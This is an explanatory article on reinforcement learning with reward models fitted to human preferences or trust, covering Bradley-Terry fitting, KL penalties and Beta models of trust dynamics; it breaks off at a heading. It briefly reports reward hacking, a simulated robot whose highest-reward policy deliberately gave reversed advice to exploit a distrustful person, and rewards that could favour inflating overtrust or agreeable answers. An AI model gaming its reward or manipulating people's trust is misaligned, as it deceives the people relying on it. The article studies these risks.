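# Using learned models of human trust or preference as reinforcement learning reward signals

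## Background: rewards, human judgements and the model between them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a computer program learns by trial and error which actions maximise a number called the reward. In a board game, the reward can simply be one for a win and zero for a loss. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for it. For example, no formula measures whether a summary is good or whether a passenger feels safe in a self-driving car, but people can answer questions about both. Designers therefore collect people's answers, fit a statistical model to them, and use the predictions of this model, called a reward model, as the agent's reward.

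The method helped to turn text predictors into chatbots, and researchers have tried versions of it on recommender systems and on robots that work alongside people. Its weakness is that the agent maximises a prediction of what people will say. That prediction can be wrong, and what people say can differ from what is good for them.

### A robot that gives advice

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a small task that contains most of the parts. A person and a robot search a series of sites in a town for threats. The robot enters each site first, scans it, and recommends that the person either put on heavy protective gear or go in without it. The person then makes the choice. Gear costs time, and going without it costs health if a threat is there. The simulation uses costs like these:

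| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | health loss 1, time 300 | health loss 100, time 50 |
| No threat | health loss 0, time 250 | health loss 0, time 30 |

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means how dangerous the site looks and how much the person trusts the robot. The robot has two possible *actions*, recommending gear or recommending none. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* at each site is the negative weighted sum of the health loss and the time. This is a task reward because it measures success at the job and contains no term for the person's opinion of the robot. If one unit of health weighs as much as five units of time and the person always follows the advice, recommending gear is the better action whenever the chance of a threat exceeds about 47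 per cent.

With one site, that would be the whole problem. Over a series of sites, advice has a second effect. The person finds out whether each recommendation was right, their trust moves up or down, and this changes the chance that they follow the next one. The robot's objective therefore has to cover the future as well. It is the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. As Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, an agent with γ at 0 pursues only the immediate reward, and it becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third of its face value.

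A *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The definition assumes that the agent can observe the state, but the advising robot cannot observe the person's trust, which is part of the state. A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this case. The agent receives observations that carry some information about the hidden part of the state, and it acts on a *belief*, defined as a probability distribution over all possible states given past observations and actions (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*). In the site-search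 task, the robot observes whether its advice matched what the person found, and it summarises its belief about trust as two running totals, one of good experiences and one of bad.

### Why designers fit a model to people

Someone could write the reward for the site search as a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a contrasting example, a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures a clean table will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. Language has the same difficulty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a chatbot as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is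 the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends the token to the text. Designers know every component exactly except the reward, which has to come from data.

Having a person score everything the agent does would take far too much time, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model reduces the human time needed by generalising from a few judgements to many cases. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to perform simulated robot movements and play Atari games with human feedback on less than one per cent of the agents' interactions. Giving that feedback took people between half an hour and five hours per task.

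The procedure is a loop:

1. *Collect judgements.* The current policy produces some behaviour and people judge it. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people pick the best of four pieces of text.
2. *Fit the reward model.* A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its scores predict the choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability that a person picks one over the other.
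3. *Compute a reward.* The model scores new behaviour that nobody has judged.
4. *Train the policy.* An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that the scores rise.
5. *Collect again.* People judge what the changed policy now does, and the designers refit the model.

The last step, continuing to collect human judgements, requires people to be available throughout training, so it is tempting to skip. Its value depends on how far the policy moves from the behaviour that people first judged. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, human labellers preferred the version trained with continued collection over the version that used only early judgements 71 per cent of the time. On the simpler task of extending a passage in a cheerful or descriptive style, continued collection made no clear difference.

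### Preference, satisfaction, trust and reliance

The same loop can run on answers to quite different questions, and it is a mistake to treat the answers as interchangeable.

A *preference* is a judgement that one recommendation is better than another. It doesn't show how good either one is, and someone who prefers the first may think both are poor. A reward model fitted to comparisons has the same limitation, so adding the same constant to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. *Satisfaction* is a judgement of how good an experience was, usually given afterwards and on a scale. Someone who came through the site search unharmed may be well satisfied with the robot even if it guessed and was lucky.

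*Trust* concerns an agent's future behaviour. The most widely used definition in automation research comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, meaning that they have something at stake.

*Reliance* is what a person does, such as putting on the gear because the robot recommended it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust by placing both in a chain, with trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. According to *Trust Us*, which compares the field's two most cited definitions, a person also weighs trust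 against the risk they perceive before forming an intention to rely or not.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people watched a robot clear a table and could step in to move an object themselves. Even those with little trust in the robot let it handle sealed plastic bottles, since a dropped bottle did no harm, but they stepped in to move the wine glass. Their reliance on the robot changed with the object even though their level of trust was the same. A designer who counts how often people accept advice and records the count as "trust" has measured a mixture of trust, stakes and convenience. In the site search, a person who already thinks a building looks dangerous will put on the gear whatever they think of the robot.

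Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust, which encourages misuse, and trust below it distrust, which encourages disuse. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. A reward that always rises with trust would reward an unreliable robot for increasing its partner's overtrust. To reward calibration, a designer must also measure how reliable the robot is, which a survey of the person's attitude cannot do.

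### State, reward or constraint

Once a designer has a model of a person, it can enter the agent in three places, with very different effects.

A model of a person's attitude, such as trust, can be part of the agent's *state*. The agent then predicts the person's behaviour because it affects the task, but receives no reward for the attitude itself. Chen and colleagues' robot, for example, was rewarded from a hand-written table that gave 1 point for clearing a bottle, 3 for clearing the wine glass and −9 for breaking it, with no entry for trust. The robot still moved the bottles first and left the glass until its estimate of trust was high, since a distrustful partner would have stepped in. Because trust matters here only as a means to task reward, an agent may also exploit low trust instead of repairing it. Guo and colleagues simulated a person who tends to do the opposite of what a distrusted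 robot recommends, and the policy that earned the most task reward included deliberately reversed advice.

Their remedy moved trust into the *reward*. At site k the robot now receives

R(k) = task reward at site k + λ(k) × [1 if its action led to a gain in trust, otherwise 0]

where λ(k) is a positive weight that shrinks as the mission goes on. Adding a term to steer what an agent learns is called reward shaping. The robot now gains from being trusted even where trust does nothing for the search. A chatbot's reward model occupies the same place, and there the predicted approval may be nearly the whole of the reward.

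The third place is a *constraint* that the attitude must not fall below some level. Yu and colleagues planned routes for a self-driving car that had to visit three junctions in order, keep the driver's trust from dropping below 2 on a seven-point scale, and reach the last junction with at least an even chance that trust was 6 or more. Their method searches for the policy most likely to meet the whole specification, so the car gains nothing by raising trust above the required levels. They note that earlier work on trust-aware planning treated trust as an implicit influence on performance and never as an explicit requirement.

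The effect of an error in the model of the person depends on where the model is used. In the state, an error leads to a bad forecast and lowers the task reward, as when the robot reaches for the glass and the person stops it. In the reward, an error that overrates some behaviour gives the agent extra reward for it, so training steers the agent towards whatever the model overrates. In a constraint, an error does most damage near the threshold, where the agent may satisfy the rule by its own estimate after the person has lost confidence. One model can also be used in two of these ways at once. Guo and colleagues' second robot uses the same trust model to forecast the person's next choice and to calculate its own bonus.

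The robot also differs from the usual chatbot set-up in that each piece of advice it gives changes its partner, whose attitude determines the next reward. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers read samples and chose among them without taking part in the interaction.

### Proxy rewards and the KL penalty

The *proxy reward* is the reward an agent trains on, as distinct from what its designers want. It can be a hand-written table or a fitted model. A fitted model carries a particular risk because it is accurate, at best, on behaviour similar to what people judged. Training changes the agent's behaviour, and a policy optimised far enough may reach behaviour that the model scores unreliably, earning reward in ways the designers did not want (reward hacking).

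For language models the common safeguard is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the model as it stood before this training began. Ziegler and colleagues write the modified reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the reply and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training gives this reply, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference policy gives it, and β (beta) scales the penalty. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. If training has made the reply ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the score. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, because its average over the policy's own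 replies equals β times that divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for using the KL penalty. It keeps some variety in the output and holds the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, people judged only the style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the coefficient β as setting how much reward justifies a departure of a given size. Choosing β is a compromise because the penalty measures only the size of a change, not whether it is an improvement, so a high β holds back good changes along with bad ones. The penalty also requires a reference policy worth staying near. Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots from scratch and had no such policy, so they relied on fresh comparisons to stop the agent from exploiting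 the reward model's weaknesses.

### Origins

Before 2017, researchers had fitted rewards to human comparisons, but mostly on small problems or with hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. They used about an hour of human time to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to demonstrate or describe in a formula. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models. Some later methods drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference data. Lambert (2025) groups these as direct alignment algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

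Trust-aware planning developed separately, in robotics. Chen and colleagues fitted their model of trust to data from online volunteers, then tested the resulting robot with 201 people in simulation and 20 in person. They wrote the reward by hand and acknowledged this as a limitation. Guo, Shi and Yang added the trust bonus in 2021. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) then examined how to design such a bonus while keeping the loss in task performance below a chosen limit. Researchers on recommender systems also began, from 2021, to build rewards from users' survey answers as an alternative to rewarding clicks and viewing time.

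## Fitting a reward model to people's preferences

Fitting a reward model for a chatbot usually starts with pairs of replies to the same prompt. Designers sample both replies from a language model already trained to imitate good answers, and an annotator marks the better one. The reward model is commonly a language model too, but its last layer outputs a single score, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a reply y.

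The annotator never supplies that score. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. As Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it, the assumption is that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function, σ, turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The model predicts an even split when the gap is 0, and predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring reply 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 and 88 per cent when it is 2. The natural logarithm of the odds converts a percentage back into a gap. For example, a 75 per cent preference means odds of 3 to 1, so the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

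Training adjusts the model to minimise the loss

L = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the reply that the annotator chose and y_l the one they rejected. For each pair, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the model scored the winner 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scored the winner 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the push is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the rejected reply, so confident mistakes cause the largest corrections.

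If many people judged one pair and 75 per cent chose the first reply, the loss would be lowest at a gap of 1.1. If they all chose it, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so the designer has to penalise large scores or stop training early. In practice a pair often gets only one label, and the model has to infer the percentages from similar pairs. The formula also fixes how preferences combine, which may not match how people actually choose. If 75 per cent prefer A to B and 75 per cent prefer B to C, the gaps add up to 2.2, so the formula predicts that 90 per cent will prefer A to C.

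### What comparisons leave undetermined

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0, and adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the fit. A reply that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a reply that scores 1 on another.

The constant does no harm for a chatbot that writes one reply and stops, since it shifts the scores of all candidate replies equally. It matters when the agent's actions affect how long the task lasts. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes the agent gain 1 point per step, so its best policy is to never reach the goal. Comparing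 clips of equal length by total reward would give the same results in both cases.

The scale of the rewards is also ambiguous. A gap of 1.1 may mean that people have a strong preference but judge carelessly, or that they have a weak preference and judge carefully. If the model divides the gap by a noise level T before applying the sigmoid, doubling both the rewards and T leaves every prediction unchanged. A learned reward therefore has no natural unit, which is a problem when adding it to another reward.

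Some inconsistency in people's answers is useful because the rate of "mistakes" carries information about how far apart the outcomes are in value. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even chances of losing 10 or winning some amount. The gamble is a bad choice if the win is worth 9 and a good one if it is worth 11. But people who never make a mistake when comparing the outcomes would rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so their answers can't show whether the gamble is worth taking.

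### Ratings, reactions and who gives them

With ratings, fitting becomes ordinary regression. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models that give separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and are trained to minimise the squared difference between these scores and the raters' own. Unlike a comparison, a rating can show that both replies to a prompt are poor. But ratings rely on people using the scale in the same way, and careful ratings of several qualities are harder to collect in bulk than simple choices. Zhang and colleagues trained one network with two outputs, one fitted to comparisons and the other to ratings. Given the same rating data, their version with 7 billion parameters outperformed a baseline with 70 billion.

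Some evidence suggests that models, like people, are more reliable when they compare cases than when they score each one alone. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) checked reward models for robots against human ratings on 1,000 test cases, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The best model reached 0.55 when it judged pairs and 0.42 when it scored one case at a time, and the other models also did better on pairs.

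A yes/no reaction, such as a thumbs-up, rates one reply rather than comparing two. Logistic regression is a natural fit for this data. It models the probability of a yes as σ(s(x, y)), and the loss is again the negative log of the probability assigned to the observed outcome. P[Love] predicts one such probability, the chance that a chatbot user will give a reply a "love" reaction. The zero point of the score is now meaningful because it corresponds to an even chance of a yes. How to interpret the score depends on which users react, though, because a user can read a good answer and leave without reacting, whereas an annotator labels every assigned pair.

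Paid annotators and ordinary users also judge differently. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators followed a written protocol that required them to search the web when checking factual claims and to run any code. Language models then used these labels as examples to label millions more pairs. Users follow no such protocol, but they know what they wanted. On the platform behind *DSArena* (2026), people vote between reports written by data-analysis agents. They most often said they preferred the winner because it was more complete, and reports with more figures and tables won more often even after adjustment for which model had written them. Three language models that judged 500 of the comparisons gave more credit than users did for formal validation and statistical support. A reward model fitted to the users' votes would therefore reward an agent for adding charts,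 while fitting it to the language models' verdicts would favor validation and statistical support.

Instructions do not ensure that annotators report their own preferences, either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. The researchers conclude that a preference label is closer to a survey response than to a direct reading of what someone values.

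### Do people add up rewards?

When the options are stretches of behaviour, such as the clips of simulated robots that Christiano and colleagues used, the Bradley–Terry formula needs one score for each clip. Researchers usually assume that people add up the reward earned during the clip. Knox and colleagues argue that this is wrong, using the example of two clips of a speeding car. One clip ends just before the car hits a brick wall. In the other, the car escapes the wall with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, but the first clip ends before the crash can lower its total, so the first clip gets the higher score.

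Their alternative is that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best ones available. Where actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the total reward that the best policy would collect from that point on. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal, so that V(start) is −5. After two steps towards the goal it has lost 2 points and V(end) is −3, which gives a regret of 0. After two steps away, it has also lost 2 points, but V(end) is −7 and the regret is 4. The summed-reward model predicts an even split between these clips. The regret model, which applies the sigmoid to the difference in regret, predicts that 98 per cent of choices go to the agent heading for the goal.

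Knox and colleagues tested whether the summed-reward model or the regret model describes people's preferences better. They taught online workers the rules and rewards of a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The summed-reward model had an average loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. The regret model therefore fit better, but neither fit closely, since these losses mean the models typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 54 and 57 per cent. In training, the regret model helped most when data were scarce. With a tenth of the preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

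The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognise a good decision when they see one. This is plausible for a van on a grid, but less so for tasks in which the judge is not an expert. If people answer by regret but the designer fits a model based on summed reward, the fitted function resembles the *advantage* of each action, which measures how much worse it is than the best action. The agent then trains on this function as though it were a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the consequences of this mistake. The two models largely coincide for chatbots that people judge on single replies, so the choice between them matters more for robots and for agents that act over many steps.

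Instead of looking for a better model of people, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer as the model assumes. They worked with the same kind of delivery game and compared three methods with control groups:

- *Showing the figures.* People saw each clip's summed reward or its regret while they chose. Their answers moved clearly towards whichever figure was on display, in groups of about 40. Outside an experiment this is impossible, since nobody knows the true reward.
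- *Training.* People learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. In groups of ten, both kinds of training shifted answers in the same game. When people moved to a new game, only the training in summed reward still had a clear effect on their answers, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them.
- *Rewording the question.* "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small shift towards summed reward compared with "Which path do you prefer?", in groups of nine. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret.

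Closer agreement between people's answers and the preference model did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to judge by summed reward answered as intended, but the reward functions learned from their answers in the same game did comparatively poorly, which the researchers attributed to the information that summed reward leaves out. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question designed to elicit one way of judging significantly shifted people towards another. The groups were small, but the results show that a question's wording affects the preferences it measures.

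### When raters disagree

Most datasets pool the labels of many people, and the reward model doesn't include who gave each label as an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything, such as the labeler's identity, that affects a label but is not an input to the model. They proved that if every pair of options is equally likely to appear in the data, the fitted scores rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others.

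Suppose that 60 of 100 raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and that the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to their choices, with A's score set at 0, gives the following:

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.2 |

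B gets the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that 58 per cent will choose it over A, but only 40 per cent do. This happens because the data include C, which nobody prefers to B. Without C, A would come first. An agent trained on these scores would produce B, which may be a sensible compromise, since no rater puts it last. But no one decided on that compromise, and it depends on which other replies happened to be in the dataset. Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. If the 60 who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40 per cent and A would win.

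The count also doesn't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American grants for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of value when a reply mentions the grants, and the other 20 per cent gain 10. The mention is worth 1.2 units on average, but four users in five choose the reply without it, so the reward model scores that reply 1.4 points higher. Regression on ratings would recover the average if people's ratings reflected these values. But the researchers proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. Comparisons do give the right ranking when disagreement acts like random noise of the same size for every option.

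Their remedy is to have the model output a spread of values for each reply instead of one score. In the simpler version, the model gives each reply a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B becomes

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. A wide spread marks a reply on which hidden differences matter.

They tested the idea on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They did not tell the model which pairs were which. When they trained on one half at a time, the reply explained 89 per cent of the variation in value for one half and 77 per cent for the other. On the combined data, that fell to 53 per cent, so the method had detected the mixture. They then looked at prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary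 reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25 per cent of cases. A second version of their method, which judged each reply by the low end of its range of estimated values, did so in 13 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the figures only describe how the models rank prepared answers. Judging replies by the low end is also a policy choice. It suits cases where one group of labels warns of harm, but it does not obviously resolve disputes over taste.

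### How accurate current reward models are

Researchers usually measure a reward model by the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the reply that people chose. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On a benchmark of real human preferences, Liu and colleagues found that eight earlier open reward models scored between 59 and 64 per cent. The same eight scored between 89 and 95 per cent on RewardBench, a popular test of chat, safety and reasoning, so a high RewardBench score is weak evidence that a model predicts people's preferences well. One of the new Skywork models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 71 per cent on the human preference benchmark.

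Results from 2026 are in a similar range. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model picked the human winner in 72 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the subject, and a public one in 57 to 71 per cent. Both did best on mathematics. The test left out ties, which made the task easier. Predictions are weaker where taste matters more. Reward models trained for *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers.

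Human disagreement limits how accurate any of these models can be. If 75 per cent of people prefer one reply, a model that always picks the majority's favourite correctly predicts 75 per cent of individual choices, and no model that sees only the text can do better. In the personalisation study, even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. An accuracy of 70 per cent may therefore be poor on questions with clear answers and close to the maximum on matters of taste. Even a model that predicted preferences perfectly could be a poor reward, because it would reproduce the raters' faults, such as favouring answers that agree with them.

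Whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy depends on how the designer uses its scores. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes n replies and the reward model picks one, so only the ranking matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The models' results had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on a new benchmark, where they have to find the correct answer among four.

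When Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning, however, those that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 per cent on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers did badly, typically when the reward model and the policy had started from different language models. The researchers advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

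Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give part of the explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are, as well as on their order. If the replies a policy is likely to write all receive nearly the same score, the policy improves slowly, even if the scores rank them correctly. They proved that, for this reason, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. The same reward model may also give clearly different scores to one policy's replies and nearly identical scores to another's.

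In the main experiment, a separate reward model replaced the human judge. A reward model built to rank every pair correctly, but with small gaps between scores, improved the policy more slowly than models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own replies correctly. After one pass through the data, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. The negative correlation is no reason to prefer inaccurate models, because it comes from only six reward models, one of which was deliberately made accurate with small score gaps. An average of spread and accuracy had the highest correlation with the improvement, at 0.94.

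Benchmarks can be poor predictors of how reward models perform, even in best-of-n sampling, when people want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) takes individual users' preferences into account. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with their ranking in reinforcement learning. The correlations for the two older benchmarks in the comparison were 0.14 at most.

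All these scores measure a reward model at one point in time, usually on replies from other language models or from the policy before training. Training then moves the policy away from the replies people judged, and Ackermann and colleagues show that adding more labels on the old replies does not generally make up for this. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, accuracy mattered more the longer training went on. Training on an inaccurate reward model with a wide spread could produce faster gains in the first few passes than training on the true reward, but the gains levelled off sooner and could then reverse.

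## Fitting a model of human trust

Trust changes as a person works with a robot, so a model of trust has to track it over time. Researchers build this model from a *trust dynamics model*, which describes how trust rises and falls with each interaction, and a *trust-behaviour model*, which describes what the person does at a given level of trust. Fitting either part requires a measure of trust, and all the available measures are incomplete.

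### Measuring trust

Questionnaires are the traditional way to measure trust. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, used one by the psychologist Bonnie Muir after each simulated search mission, with nine questions answered on sliders from 0 to 100. But a questionnaire at the end of a mission gives only one reading, which Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call a "snapshot" view. Two people can finish with the same level of trust even though one has been gaining it and the other losing it.

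Asking people about their trust more often shows these changes. Bhat and colleagues had people set a single trust slider after each of 40 search sites, and paused the mission clock each time. In real work the clock keeps running, and a busy operator may have no time to answer. People may also use the scale differently from one another, as with ratings of chatbot replies. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) converted a seven-point scale to percentages, counting the neutral point as 50 and the points above it as 70, 90 and 100. They acknowledge that the real distance between neighbouring points may vary along the scale and from person to person.

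Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, tried a quicker method. Twenty-one people supervised a simulated drone that followed roads, forest paths and coastlines. Every five to ten seconds, a gamepad prompted them to press a button for "trust gained", "trust lost" or "trust unchanged". Several said they had pressed buttons hastily or by accident, so Xu's model of the presses had to include an error rate.

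Behaviour can be recorded without asking people questions. In Xu's experiment, the trust people reported after each session was strongly related to how often they took control of the drone, more so than to how often the drone failed. But when people repeated the same routes, they took control about as often as before while their trust ratings changed noticeably. People also take control for reasons unrelated to trust, such as wanting the drone to follow a different road.

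Physiological signals can be measured continuously. Guo and Yang describe earlier attempts to infer trust from brain activity, skin conductance and eye movements. The sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise, and a designer still needs people's ratings to interpret the signals.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang's model predicts trust from the robot's record of successes and failures. It treats trust as a random number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β:

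trust ~ Beta(α, β), with predicted trust = α / (α + β)

α is a running total of the person's good experiences with the robot and β a running total of the bad ones. Their starting values represent the attitude that the person brings to the first task. After each task, in the version that Guo and colleagues printed in 2023,

new α = α + wˢ × p
new β = β + wᶠ × (1 − p)

where p is the robot's performance from 0 to 1, and wˢ and wᶠ are the weights that this person gives to success and failure. A complete success adds wˢ to α, and a complete failure adds wᶠ to β. (The 2021 paper on reverse psychology prints these two cases the wrong way round.)

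If α = 10, β = 5, wˢ = 1 and wᶠ = 2, predicted trust is 10/15, or 0.67. A success raises it to 11/16, or 0.69, and a failure lowers it to 10/17, or 0.59. A performance of 0.5 adds 0.5 to α and 1 to β, which lowers trust to 0.64.

Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three findings from earlier experiments. The first is *continuity*, meaning that present trust depends on previous trust. The model has this property because each update starts from the existing totals.

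*Negativity bias* means that a failure usually changes trust more than a success does. In the example, the fall is almost four times the rise, partly because failure has the larger weight. Even with equal weights of 1, a failure would lower trust by twice as much as a success would raise it, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. The bias can disappear when trust is low. If α were 5 and β were 10, a success would raise trust by 0.042 and a failure would lower it by 0.039, even with the original weights.

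*Stabilisation* means that trust settles down over repeated interactions. With α = 100 and β = 50, predicted trust is again 0.67, but a failure now lowers it only to 0.66. If the robot succeeds in a constant fraction r of tasks, predicted trust approaches

r wˢ / [r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ]

With weights of 1 for successes and 2 for failures, trust in a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.82, and trust in one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time settles at 0.67. If people used the scale to state the success rate they expected, these figures would mean they permanently underrated the robot.

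Fitting the model to a person means finding the starting values of α and β and the two weights. Guo and Yang choose the values that make the person's reported trust most probable, while favouring values that were common among earlier participants. This lets them start with few ratings from a new person.

They tested the model on data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones. The drones' threat detectors were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model received the first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, along with the data from the other 38 people. Its root mean square error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older linear model.

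Some of this accuracy comes from continuing to ask people for ratings. The error was 0.059 when they gave one every second trial and 0.085 when they gave one every 25th. Guo and Yang did not test the simple rule of repeating a person's latest rating, which might have done well because most people's trust stabilized. The model fitted poorly for one group whose ratings rose and fell throughout, and for four people who reported almost no trust whatever the drones did.

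The test used only complete successes and failures, so predicted trust could change only at the end of a trial. Dagdanov and colleagues extended the model to update trust during a task. Their robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle in 20 steps. A reward function learned from human demonstrations scored each step between −1 and 1. Scores above a fitted threshold added to α and lower scores added to β, and the model gradually gave less weight to older experience.

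They compared this version with the original in five test runs. It was less accurate after the first two, with errors of 9.3 and 0.9 percentage points against the original's 5.6 and 0.1. After the next three, when trust was lower, its errors were between 0.2 and 8.9 points, while the original's were between 18 and 19. All the ratings came from one participant, a 25-year-old man with experience of working with robots. He gave them only at the end of each run, so there were no ratings to check the model's estimates against during a run. In one successful run, its estimate of his trust fell from 16 per cent to below 10 and then rose to 21.

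### Inferring trust from what people do

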